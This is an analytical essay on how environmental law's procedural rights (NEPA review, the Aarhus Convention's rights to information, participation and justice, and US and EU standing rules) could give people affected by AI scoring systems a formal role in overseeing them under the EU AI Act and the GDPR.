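# Giving People Affected by AI Systems a Formal Role in Risk Oversight: Lessons from Environmental Law

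## Impact assessment and the rights of affected people

An impact assessment is a written study of the likely effects of a planned project or system, made before the decision to go ahead. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in the United States in 1970, required federal agencies to make such studies, and lawmakers elsewhere have copied them many times since. Environmental law gives people whom a project may affect the right to find out about its risks, comment on the study of those risks, and challenge that study before a court or another review body. These rights are procedural, so they govern how an authority reaches a decision but do not guarantee a particular outcome. Since about 2015, some scholars have proposed something similar for people affected by artificial intelligence (AI), meaning anyone who is the subject of a decision that an AI system helps to make,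 or who bears the system's effects, whether or not they use it.

An Austrian case illustrates the rights that people affected by automated decisions have at present. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the credit rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK, whose credit score was good, complained to the data protection authority. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court later found the firm had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by withholding "meaningful information about the logic involved". The dispute then went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In February 2025 the court held that CK was entitled to an explanation that let her understand the decision and challenge it, according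 to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

CK's rights under the ruling began with the refusal and covered only her own file. The ruling gave her no say in judging the risks of the scoring system. She could not use the ruling to ask, before the firm started using the system, how often it would give low scores to people who pay their bills, or to argue that nobody needs an automated credit check for a €10 phone contract.

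Individual redress lets a person contest a decision about herself and, if she wins, have it explained or corrected. A formal role in oversight lets people take part in judging whether an organisation should use an AI system at all, on whom, and with what safeguards. The rights in environmental law are mostly of this second kind. For example, a resident can comment on a planned motorway without first showing that she has been harmed.

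A British case shows how much harm redress can miss. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review. The department said that its staff would make all the decisions. If the model picks a claimant and staff then clear her, she has been through an investigation, with whatever stress and delay it brought, but has no adverse decision to appeal. Nor can she tell from her own case whether the model picks one group of claimants far more often than another for no good reason.

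Redress, however, can change a result in a way that a formal role cannot. CK could end up with her contract, whereas an authority can listen to a hundred objectors and still go ahead. A good individual case may also expose a fault in the whole system, but only late, and only if somebody finds out that a score existed and has the patience to contest it.

### The steps of a NEPA review

NEPA applies to federal agencies, but it also affects private projects, because an agency's decision to permit or fund a project may be an action the law covers. The lead agency is responsible for the content of the assessment even when the developer drafts it.

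The agency first decides how much study the project needs, a step usually called screening. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), an overview from the research arm of Congress, describes three levels. If the project belongs to a category of actions that normally do no significant harm, the agency applies a "categorical exclusion" and writes no study. If it expects no significant effects, or does not know, it writes an environmental assessment of up to 75 pages, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study further. If it expects significant effects, it must prepare the full assessment, called an environmental impact statement (EIS). The great majority of federal actions fall under exclusions, and agencies typically invite comment when they create such a category but not when they apply it to a particular project.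 The agency's own screening decision therefore usually leaves the public no chance to comment on the individual project.

If a project needs an EIS, the agency publishes a notice of intent. NEPA requires the agency to ask in the notice for public comments on likely impacts, alternatives and any relevant information. This stage, called scoping, sets the questions the study must answer. A farmer who knows that a field floods every few years does best to mention it then, before the consultants plan their surveys.

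The agency then writes the draft statement, which must cover the project's reasonably foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, a reasonable range of alternatives, and any resources it would permanently use up. According to a House Natural Resources Committee (2025) memo for a hearing that July, the usual timetable allows at least 45 days for comment on the draft, followed by a final statement, a 30-day wait, and the record of decision. Before issuing the final statement, the agency generally considers the substantive comments and responds to them, but it does not have to change the statement because of them.

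In judicial review, a court can examine the record of decision to determine whether the agency followed the law in reaching its decision. However, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), in force since 3 December 2026, limits lawsuits seeking this review (Joule Post, *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026).

These steps do not all have the same legal basis. For nearly five decades the Council on Environmental Quality, an office under the President, maintained regulations that applied to every agency, but it rescinded all of them in April 2025. The request for comments in the notice of intent survived because it is in the statute, while comment on the draft then depended on agencies' own procedures and habits. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, while BAAJA was still a bill,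 lists writing public comment into NEPA as one of its aims. Agencies have until June 2027 to redraft their procedures, so the order of the steps is long established but the details may change within a year.

NEPA governs how an agency decides but leaves the choice to the agency. The Supreme Court wrote that it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The text senators proposed for the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (BAAJA; U.S. Senate, 2026) makes this explicit in a clause under which nothing in NEPA mandates a particular outcome. An affected person can therefore use NEPA to make an agency study a problem and publish its findings, but not to make it stop the project. An AI law that copied this model would have the same limit.

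### The Aarhus Convention

NEPA benefits the public by placing duties on agencies, whereas the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 United Nations treaty whose members are mainly European, gives the public rights that authorities must respect. The European Commission describes three of these rights.

The right of access to information entitles people to environmental information that public authorities hold, including information about policies that affect the environment and about threats to public health. Authorities must publish some of it without being asked and provide more on request. People can request information even when no project has been proposed, and in this respect the right goes further than the NEPA process.

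Public participation rules require authorities to let the public and environmental groups take part in decisions on projects and on wider plans and programmes. The Aarhus Convention uses the term "public concerned" for people who are affected by a decision or have an interest in it, and who meets that definition is a separate legal question.

Access to justice entitles people to have a court or another independent body review whether authorities have respected their rights to information and participation and complied with environmental law in general. Without it, those two rights would depend on the authorities' goodwill.

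The EU and all 27 of its member states are parties to the Aarhus Convention. Two EU directives from 2003 require member states to put the convention's rights to information and participation into national law. The EU has no general directive on access to justice, and the CJEU has developed much of the law case by case, so of the three rights, this one varies most in strength by country and subject.

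### Who assesses the risks of an AI system

The EU's 2024 AI Act is the closest thing to an impact assessment law for AI, and it divides responsibilities among providers, deployers and regulators. The provider develops a system or has it developed. If the system is high-risk, the provider must identify and reduce the risks, document what it did and check that the result meets the Act's requirements, in most cases without an outside examiner. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's performance. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. The regulator, normally a national market surveillance authority, can demand documents and order corrections. For some systems the regulator is instead the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.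 According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. A firm that scores people's credit with software it wrote would assess the risks twice, without any outside opinion either time.

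In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues compare assessments in several fields and argue that an assessment creates accountability only when it goes before a forum with the power to demand changes. They point out that a company that commissions a study of its own effects on human rights also decides which findings to act on, and so acts as its own forum. The AI Act avoids this, at least on paper, because the regulator is separate from the company. But the people affected neither provide the assessment nor judge it.

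NEPA also relies on self-assessment: a federal agency that plans a dam assesses the dam's environmental effects itself. The difference is that the agency does so in public, while people can still object, and a court may later review the record.

The EU AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, puts detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency about such things as AI-generated images, and leaves most other uses alone, with separate rules for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit or welfare, or if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and lifts.

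The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, finds the Act's overall structure intact but notes that the amendments also ease the rules on FRIAs. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they now stand:

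| Date | Rules that apply from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III |
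| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in the products of Annex I |

People scored by existing systems may wait even longer than these dates suggest. Orrick notes that a system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the Annex III duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private credit-scoring system in use today could therefore stay outside these duties for years if its maker leaves it largely unchanged. In the meantime, people like CK can rely on the GDPR, which gives them individual redress and requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky uses of personal data.

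Legal scholars began proposing to fill this gap from environmental law about a decade ago. In 2015 Michael Froomkin suggested that organisations planning mass surveillance publish notices modelled on the EIS, and in 2017 Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) drew directly on NEPA in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. They proposed a procedure of notice, comment and challenge that public agencies would follow before acquiring a system. They contrasted it with the DPIA, which organisations do not share with the public and which has no built-in outside review.

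Later work has been more guarded. Writing again in 2021, Selbst observed that the firms building the technology would have to carry out the assessments. He expected better designs only from firms that already felt some social obligation. He thought the stronger reason for the scheme was that it would make firms disclose information policymakers could use, whatever the firms' motives. Metcalf and colleagues worried about what the assessors would measure. They noted that an environmental study measures the pollutant in a river but not the illness of the people who drink from it. An AI assessment can similarly measure an error rate but not the harm to the people affected. They proposed involving affected communities in deciding what to measure.

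## Who counts as affected

Any scheme that gives affected people a say needs a rule for deciding who they are. Environmental law usually applies a loose rule to taking part and a strict one to going to court. Anybody may comment on a draft environmental impact statement, including people who live nowhere near the project, because an extra comment adds little work for the agency beyond reading it. A lawsuit can delay a project for years, so judges first ask what the person suing has at stake. The right to bring a case is called "standing". American judges base it on injury to the person suing, whereas the Aarhus Convention extends it to a wider public.

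### Personal injury in American courts

In 1969 the US Forest Service approved Walt Disney's plan for a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a remote valley in California's Sierra Nevada, for 14,000 visitors a day. The Sierra Club, a conservation group with about 78,000 members, sued. It argued that its long record of protecting the mountains entitled it to represent the public, though it could have named members who camped in the valley. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972).

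The decision still gave environmental groups most of what they needed. The majority accepted that spoiling a landscape injures the people who enjoy it, even if nobody loses money and many people share the loss. But a plaintiff had to be "himself among the injured". If a special interest in the subject were enough, the justices wrote, they saw no objective reason to turn away any other sincere group, "however small or short-lived", or any individual with the same concern. The club only had to amend its complaint to mention members who used the valley, and once in court it could argue the public's case too.

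The club was reluctant to do so because the people who used the valley, such as campers, anglers and guides, would probably have supported development, according to Selmi's history of the case, as described in a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work. People with a personal stake in a place do not always want to protect it. Justice Douglas, dissenting, would have let the valley itself sue, with people who knew it well speaking on its behalf.

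Twenty years later the test had hardened. Defenders of Wildlife, another conservation group, objected to a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting on endangered species before they funded projects abroad. Two members swore that they had visited the habitats of the Nile crocodile and the Asian elephant and meant to return. One of them, asked when she would go back to Sri Lanka, said that she did not know. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the majority held that such "some day" intentions fell short, and it set out what every plaintiff in a federal court must show:

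- **Injury in fact:** harm to a legally protected interest that is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has either happened already or is imminent.
- **Causation:** a link between that harm and the conduct the plaintiff complains of, rather than the independent choices of somebody outside the case.
- **Redressability:** a likelihood, and not just a hope, that a ruling in the plaintiff's favour would put the harm right.

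People whom the government regulates directly usually pass this test easily, but people who complain that it has regulated somebody else too lightly have a much harder time, because their injury depends on what that other party does. *What's Standing After Lujan* (1992) treats this distinction as central to the opinion. The distinction matters for AI because almost everyone who wants stricter oversight of a company's system is in the second group.

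A footnote in the opinion relaxes the test for procedural rights. If a federal agency is about to license a dam without preparing an environmental impact statement, a person who lives next to the site can sue, even though she cannot prove that the study would change the decision and the dam may take years to finish. The court excuses her from the normal standards of redressability and immediacy, but she still needs a concrete interest of her own, such as a house that the dam might flood, which someone at the other end of the country would lack. This example predates BAAJA, which since 3 December 2026 has added its own "direct harm" rule for lawsuits over NEPA reviews.

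*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, decided in 2000, made injury easier to prove. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2000) recounts, the operator of a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina had exceeded its permit's limits on mercury discharges into the Tyger River 489 times. Members of Friends of the Earth said that they used the river less because they worried about their health and the fish. The trial judge found no harm to the environment. Seven Supreme Court justices held that plaintiffs had to show injury to themselves, not to the environment, and that a reasonable concern that had changed their habits was enough. They also held that fines could redress the injury, even though the money went to the Treasury, because fines deter further violations.

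Justice Scalia objected that if the pollution had not harmed the river, it could not have harmed the people who used it. In *The Law of Words*, Cassuto (2004) criticizes both sides and calls the distinction between injury to the plaintiff and harm to the environment "nonsensical". The ruling still has a practical benefit for people who face a risk they cannot measure, because they do not have to win the scientific argument before a judge will hear them.

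### The "public concerned" in Europe

Under the Aarhus Convention, a person can belong to the "public concerned" by having an interest in a decision, without showing an injury. The treaty presumes that a group promoting environmental protection has such an interest if it meets any requirements in national law, so the group does not have to identify a member who is personally affected.

A German case tested the strength of the presumption. The energy company Trianel planned a coal-fired power station of up to 750 megawatts at Lünen, within eight kilometres of five protected conservation areas, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Don't mention the Umwelt* (2011). A regional branch of BUND, the German member of Friends of the Earth, argued that the environmental assessment was inadequate. German law, however, let plaintiffs, including associations, rely only on rules that protect individuals.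 A neighbour could invoke limits on air pollution, which protect her health, but nobody could invoke rules on habitats, which protect nature for the public in general.

In May 2011 the CJEU ruled that Germany could not restrict environmental groups in this way. *Environmental NGOs to be allowed access* (2011) explains that the law deems such groups to have rights that a project can impair, and that those rights must include national rules implementing EU environmental law and EU rules that apply directly. BUND could therefore rely on the Habitats Directive. Before the ruling, a German authority could approve a project in breach of habitat law and no private party could challenge the breach in court.

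Later cases widened standing further. ClientEarth's *Top German court relies upon the Aarhus Convention to confer standing* reports that a German court set aside a national rule that had stopped an association from challenging a cut in the size of protected areas in Bavaria. In 2022 the CJEU held that environmental groups must be able to contest the approval of vehicles fitted with devices that weaken their emission controls. Individuals still need a personal connection to the case, but a modest one can be enough. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice ensures standing for individuals to challenge breaches* (2020) describes a ruling that people who legitimately use a body of water can challenge a decision that unlawfully harms it.

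The committee that monitors compliance with the Aarhus Convention has said that countries need not let everyone sue over everything, but that their criteria for who can sue must not be so strict that they shut out nearly all environmental organisations.

The CJEU is much stricter about lawsuits against the EU's own institutions. Under its 1963 *Plaumann* test, a person whom a measure does not address must show "individual concern", which in practice means belonging to a closed group whose members were identifiable when the institution adopted the measure. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, an article on environmental access to justice, concludes that environmental groups almost never pass, because pollution affects open-ended groups of people. So the more people a measure harms, the less likely it is that any of them can challenge it. The CJEU responds that the EU treaties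 rank above the Aarhus Convention, and that people can still challenge an EU measure indirectly by suing in a national court, which can refer a question about the measure to the CJEU. That route works only if there is a national decision to challenge.

In 2017 the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found the EU in breach of the Convention. EU lawmakers did not change the *Plaumann* standing test. Instead, in 2021 they widened the Aarhus Regulation, which lets environmental groups ask an EU institution to review its own decision. Groups can now request review of measures of general application, such as the renewed approval of a weedkiller ingredient. Since April 2023 other members of the public can also request review, through a lawyer or an environmental group. They must show either that the measure impairs their rights and affects them directly and differently from the general public,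 or that 4,000 people from at least five member states support the request, with at least 250 from each.

The European Commission received 48 requests for review between 2007 and the reform, and 69 between December 2021 and July 2025. But when *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* appeared, the Commission had received none under the new rules for the general public. Groups with staff and lawyers evidently use the right to request a review, but scattered citizens had not managed to gather the required 4,000 signatures across five countries. Requests also achieve little, since none of those made before the reform led the Commission to change or withdraw a decision, and a court can afterwards examine only the Commission's reply.

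### Who an AI system affects

The EU AI Act applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union", among others, but does not define the term. Two of its provisions, as adopted in 2024, point to different meanings. The right to an explanation belongs to an affected person who is subject to a decision, as CK was when the phone company turned her down. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027, must identify the people and groups "likely to be affected" by the system's use. These could include the children of a mother whose benefits a system stops. Until regulators or judges settle the question, the organisation that writes the assessment will largely decide who counts as affected.

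Environmental law had an easier task. Residents learn about a motorway by the time the surveyors arrive, and they can find each other because they live along the route. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked her, and the others it ranked low are strangers in other cities. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that problems of standing and expertise keep such people from forming a public with shared interests. The paper attributes this to machine learning itself, because a model learns from data about a population, so a harm can originate in the treatment of a whole group, while the law gives remedies to individuals. Its example is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after using facial recognition. He could demand changes to the police's use of the technology only because it had injured him personally.

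Some harms have victims whom nobody can ever identify. A fraud detector might wrongly flag 4% of honest benefit claimants overall but 6% of those from one minority. Among 10,000 honest claimants from that minority, it would wrongly flag 600 instead of 400. The disparity would harm 200 people, but nobody could identify them, and each of the 600 would have only a one-in-three chance of being among them. Discrimination law can help here because unequal treatment may itself count as an injury, but it does not help people whom a careless system harms at random.

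American courts also distinguish between suffering a harm and being at risk of one. TransUnion, a credit agency, sold a service that compared only people's first and last names with a US Treasury list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his name matched. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert on their files, and the jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that only 1,853 of them could claim damages over the inaccurate files, because theirs were the only reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses in the period at issue. The majority found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, and compared a misleading alert that stays in a company's database to an insulting letter that its author never sends.

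The 6,332 argued that TransUnion could have sent out their alerts at any time. The majority held that a risk of future harm cannot by itself support a claim for damages, although an imminent and substantial risk can support a request for an order to prevent the harm. It also found that these people had not shown that living with the risk had hurt them. Few could have shown that without knowing about the alert, so TransUnion's failure to tell them also weakened their case.

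A lawsuit over an AI risk score that nobody has yet used would probably fail in the same way, and Congress could not change that by declaring the score unlawful. The majority wrote that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact". If a factory in Maine pollutes a neighbour's land, the neighbour can sue, but a stranger in Hawaii cannot, even if a statute authorises him to.

People at risk have a more promising argument in the footnote about the dam. If a statute required a public agency to assess the impact of a scoring system before adopting it, someone already receiving the affected benefit would be in roughly the same position as the dam's neighbour. If the agency skipped the assessment, she could ask a court to order it without proving that it would change the agency's decision. A judge might still find the threat of a low score less concrete than the threat of a flood.

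The worst harms that people fear from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, would fall on everyone, as an engineered epidemic would. US federal courts refuse to hear generalised grievances, in which a plaintiff asserts only the interest that every citizen has in the government obeying the law. A widely shared harm can still support a claim, since the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Lujan* that many people can each suffer a concrete injury, as in a mass fraud. Victims would therefore have standing after a catastrophe, but anyone suing beforehand would have to show that the harm was imminent, and experts disagree about whether it will happen at all.

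She would also have to show that winning would help. Four justices in *Lujan* noted that the United States had paid less than 10% of the cost of the Sri Lankan project and that nothing suggested the project would stop without the money. A developer could similarly argue that its competitors would carry on if a court halted its model. That reasoning would bind federal courts, but the nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026, including Public Citizen, rely on California law.

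Europeans would face a similar obstacle. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models as part of the European Commission, so anyone contesting one of its decisions directly would have difficulty meeting the *Plaumann* test, because a risk to everybody creates no closed group. The Aarhus Regulation would help only if the decision broke environmental law, and no equivalent exists for AI.

### Choosing who may sue

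In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court defended the individual injury requirement as a rough way to leave the decision to sue with the people who have to live with the result. The requirement also gives judges concrete facts to work with and stops activists from dragging somebody into a dispute she would rather avoid. For AI, though, it wrongly excludes people who do not know that a system scored them, people who cannot tell whether a disparity harmed them, and everybody at risk of a harm that has not yet happened. The rare person who can discover and prove what a system did to her may sue, but usually only after the event, and she has little reason to continue once the company offers her what she wanted.

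Recognised associations can fill much of that gap. A group can collect hundreds of complaints, notice a pattern that no single complainant could see, and carry on after one claimant has settled. *Trianel* shows that associations can also enforce rules whose breach has no individual victim. In the Netherlands, civil society groups were among the plaintiffs against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The Aarhus Regulation's record gives little support to fears of too many cases. There were 69 requests in about three and a half years, from a union of some 450 million people.

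Legislators can set criteria for which groups qualify, as the Aarhus Convention allows. This is a workable answer to the justices' objection in 1972 that no objective line separates one sincere group from another. The GDPR already sets such criteria for personal data. It lets member states authorise nonprofit bodies with public-interest aims and a record in data protection to bring cases without instructions from anyone affected.

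A more serious difficulty is that a group may not represent the people it speaks for. The Sierra Club and the campers at Mineral King wanted different things, and a digital rights group might likewise oppose a credit model that helps recent immigrants get loans. Requiring groups to publish their funding and consult the people they speak for would reduce this problem but not remove it. In US federal courts, an association can also sue only if it has an injured member or an injury of its own. To challenge a secret scoring system, a group with no injury of its own would have to find a member who had been scored, and the secrecy may make that impossible.

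A statutory representative is a body that the law appoints to act for others, such as an equality commission, an ombudsman or a works council, which represents employees in many European workplaces. It need not wait for somebody to come forward. The law can let it inspect records and compare how a system treats different groups, which makes it well suited to addressing statistical harm. Because an elected government sets it up, it also answers the argument in *Lujan* that vindicating the public interest is a job for Congress and the President. But the government also appoints its members and decides its budget, and may not welcome a case against its own welfare department. Justice Douglas warned in his 1972 dissent that regulators come to favour the industries they oversee. Metcalf and colleagues make much the same point about AI regulators, so they want the public to be able to challenge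 the regulator's judgments as well as the developer's conduct. A statutory representative works best alongside associations, which can hold it to account if it does nothing.

Letting anyone sue would suit frontier models, since everyone bears the risk, and would spare courts long arguments about who qualifies. The Endangered Species Act comes close to this by letting "any person" bring a suit. But in *Lujan* the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not allow Congress to give everyone a right to sue over government procedure regardless of injury. The justices feared that judges would take over the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out. Letting anyone sue would also allow competitors to use lawsuits to delay a rival's product. The EU's 4,000-supporter rule is a compromise between a right for everyone and a right for those directly affected, but it has produced no results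 so far.

These objections concern lawsuits and are far weaker as arguments against letting anyone comment. A person who has never applied for a benefit may know that a similar scoring system failed elsewhere, and an agency can check her claim without asking whether the system will ever score her.

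## The right to information

People can comment on a scoring system, or find a group to challenge it, only if they know it exists. Environmental law lets people request information, requires authorities and companies to publish it without being asked, and requires somebody to warn those in danger. Requests and published data mostly help people who are already looking, such as journalists and campaign groups. A warning can reach people who have no idea that anything is wrong, and most people scored by an AI system are in that position.

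### Information on request

Article 4 of the Aarhus Convention lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information without saying why. The authority must answer as soon as possible and within a month, or within two months if the request is large or complicated. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and explain how to appeal.

The treaty allows an authority to refuse a request that is manifestly unreasonable or too general, or that concerns unfinished material. The authority can also withhold information if releasing it would harm, for example, national defence, a trial, someone's privacy or a company's legitimate commercial secrets. It must read these exceptions narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Even when a company claims commercial secrecy, the authority must release information about emissions if it is relevant to protecting the environment.

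In 2019 the EU's General Court applied a similar rule in EU law to glyphosate, a weedkiller. The European Food Safety Authority had refused to release unpublished industry studies of whether glyphosate was toxic or caused cancer, partly to protect the companies' commercial interests. The court annulled the refusals, reasoning that the public needs to know both what a product releases and what those releases are likely to do.

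The EU AI Act has no such rule. An equivalent would stop companies from keeping secret a system's error rates, or how those rates differ between groups of people, while still protecting the code. Ordinary freedom of information laws let people ask public bodies about their AI systems but generally do not cover private companies.

People do have a right to data about themselves. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, an organisation must normally answer a request for access within a month, and if it made a fully automated decision, it must explain the logic involved. When CK used this right after the phone company turned her down, Dun & Bradstreet Austria replied that its scoring method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally allowed companies to refuse access on that ground. The CJEU held in 2025 that a country cannot settle the conflict between access and trade secrecy in advance. A company that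 pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU added that sending CK a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be.

As under Article 4, someone other than the company now decides what stays secret. But the authority weighs the company's interests only against CK's, not against what other customers would gain from knowing how the score works. CK might learn that a different address would have raised her score, but not how many other people who pay their bills had lost points for their addresses.

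The duty to explain the logic is also limited to decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the CJEU extended that category to include a credit score on which a lender draws strongly, but an organisation whose staff actually weigh the score against other evidence can still argue that it owes no such explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap because it applies even when a human makes the decision. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, the person affected can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

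It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI postpones only Chapter III of the Act. If so, Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III. A deployer could argue that no system is high-risk until those rules apply in December 2027, and that it does not have to explain its decisions before then.

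Meanwhile, the older right may shrink. A wider set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, which are not yet law, would also change the GDPR to let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), running coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It also reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. The site gives the example of Uber drivers, who used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Under the new rule, a company could try to refuse requests like theirs because the drivers wanted the data for a labour dispute.

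### Information published without request

Because an authority can release only the information it has, Article 5 of the Aarhus Convention requires countries to make sure that information about planned and existing activities reaches their authorities, as well as to publish it. Authorities must put this information in public databases, report on the state of the environment at least every four years, and warn people at once of an imminent threat. UNECE's *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), the treaty's official but non-binding guide, treats this duty of "collection and dissemination" separately from access on request.

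The best-known published register is older than the convention. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the US Congress passed a law that makes factories report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release each year. The law does not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out, in June 1989. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about a decade.

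Some of that fall reflected changes in reporting rather than in pollution. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the factories' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that companies had reported. A factory also has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount, so one that cuts its use to just below the threshold can stop reporting, although it may still release nearly as much. Bennear (2008) estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

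It is also unclear how much of the real fall in releases came from publicity. All the factories covered at the start began reporting in the same year, and nobody had comparable figures from before, so researchers cannot compare them with similar factories that kept their releases private. Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990, which may explain part of the fall. The share prices are good evidence that investors noticed the figures, but the halving of releases is only weak evidence that disclosure reduced pollution.

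Drinking water allows a better test because its disclosure rules depend on a supplier's size. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for customers that lists contaminants and any breaches of federal standards. Those serving at least 10,000 people must mail it. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the rule cut total violations by 30–44% among suppliers that had to mail the report, and more severe health violations by 40–57%.

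*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the analysis to the whole country, using records of 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. The study paired suppliers above each size threshold with similar ones below it and compared how violations changed in the two groups once the rule took effect. Suppliers serving more than 500 people, which at least had to publish the report in a local newspaper, committed on average about 0.04 fewer health violations a year than they otherwise would have, a drop of about a third. The effect lasted through all four years of data after the rule took effect. The evidence on whether mailing the report reduced violations further was mixed.

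Suppliers serving 500 people or fewer also had to write the report, but had to supply it only on request. The study therefore compares information available on request with information sent to everyone, and finds a sizeable advantage for the second. This is a point in favour of Article 5 over Article 4.

The researchers could no longer detect any improvement when they excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people and controlled more fully for size, so large suppliers may account for much of the estimated effect. The data were also incomplete, because states reported only about three quarters of health violations to the EPA. Earlier research had found that some suppliers sampled their water in ways that helped them avoid detecting violations, which the national data could not reveal.

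The researchers changed their minds about why disclosure worked. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead thought that suppliers feared a political reaction from customers. They considered market pressure implausible because a household cannot easily change its water company, and they doubted that suppliers learned anything from compiling the report, since they already sent the same data to the state. But the national study found no consistent difference between richer and poorer areas, or between Democratic and Republican ones. Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that having to report led suppliers to improve how they ran their systems, though they had no data on suppliers' internal procedures to check this.

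On either account, the water rule had features that many disclosure laws lack. A supplier could not decide whether the rule covered it, because that depended on how many people it served. The supplier's report compared its water with legal limits, so a customer could recognise a failure without knowing any chemistry. The supplier could also act on a failure, for example by changing how it treated the water. The Toxics Release Inventory had no legal limits to compare against, but it put comparable figures for thousands of factories in one place, where reporters and investors could rank them.

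### Registers of AI systems

The AI Act's counterpart is a public EU database of high-risk systems, due in December 2027 because it falls under the postponed duties. Providers must register systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III before selling them or putting them into service. Public bodies must also register their own use of such a system and add a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Private deployers do not have to register their use. Some, such as banks that score people's credit, must carry out a FRIA, but they send the results to the market surveillance authority and do not have to publish them. Someone in CK's position could therefore find a credit-scoring product in the database but not the phone company that used it on her.

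The database could still hold useful figures. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires most entries to include the system's instructions for use, which must state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. But these are the provider's measurements, and they may not match how the system performs when a benefits office uses it on its own claimants.

Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the EU register that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Their entries leave out the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment. Secrecy is easy to defend for a particular investigation, but harder to defend for a general statement of how border software might affect people's rights, especially since asylum seekers have few other ways of finding out. Critical infrastructure systems go into national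 registers instead of the EU one.

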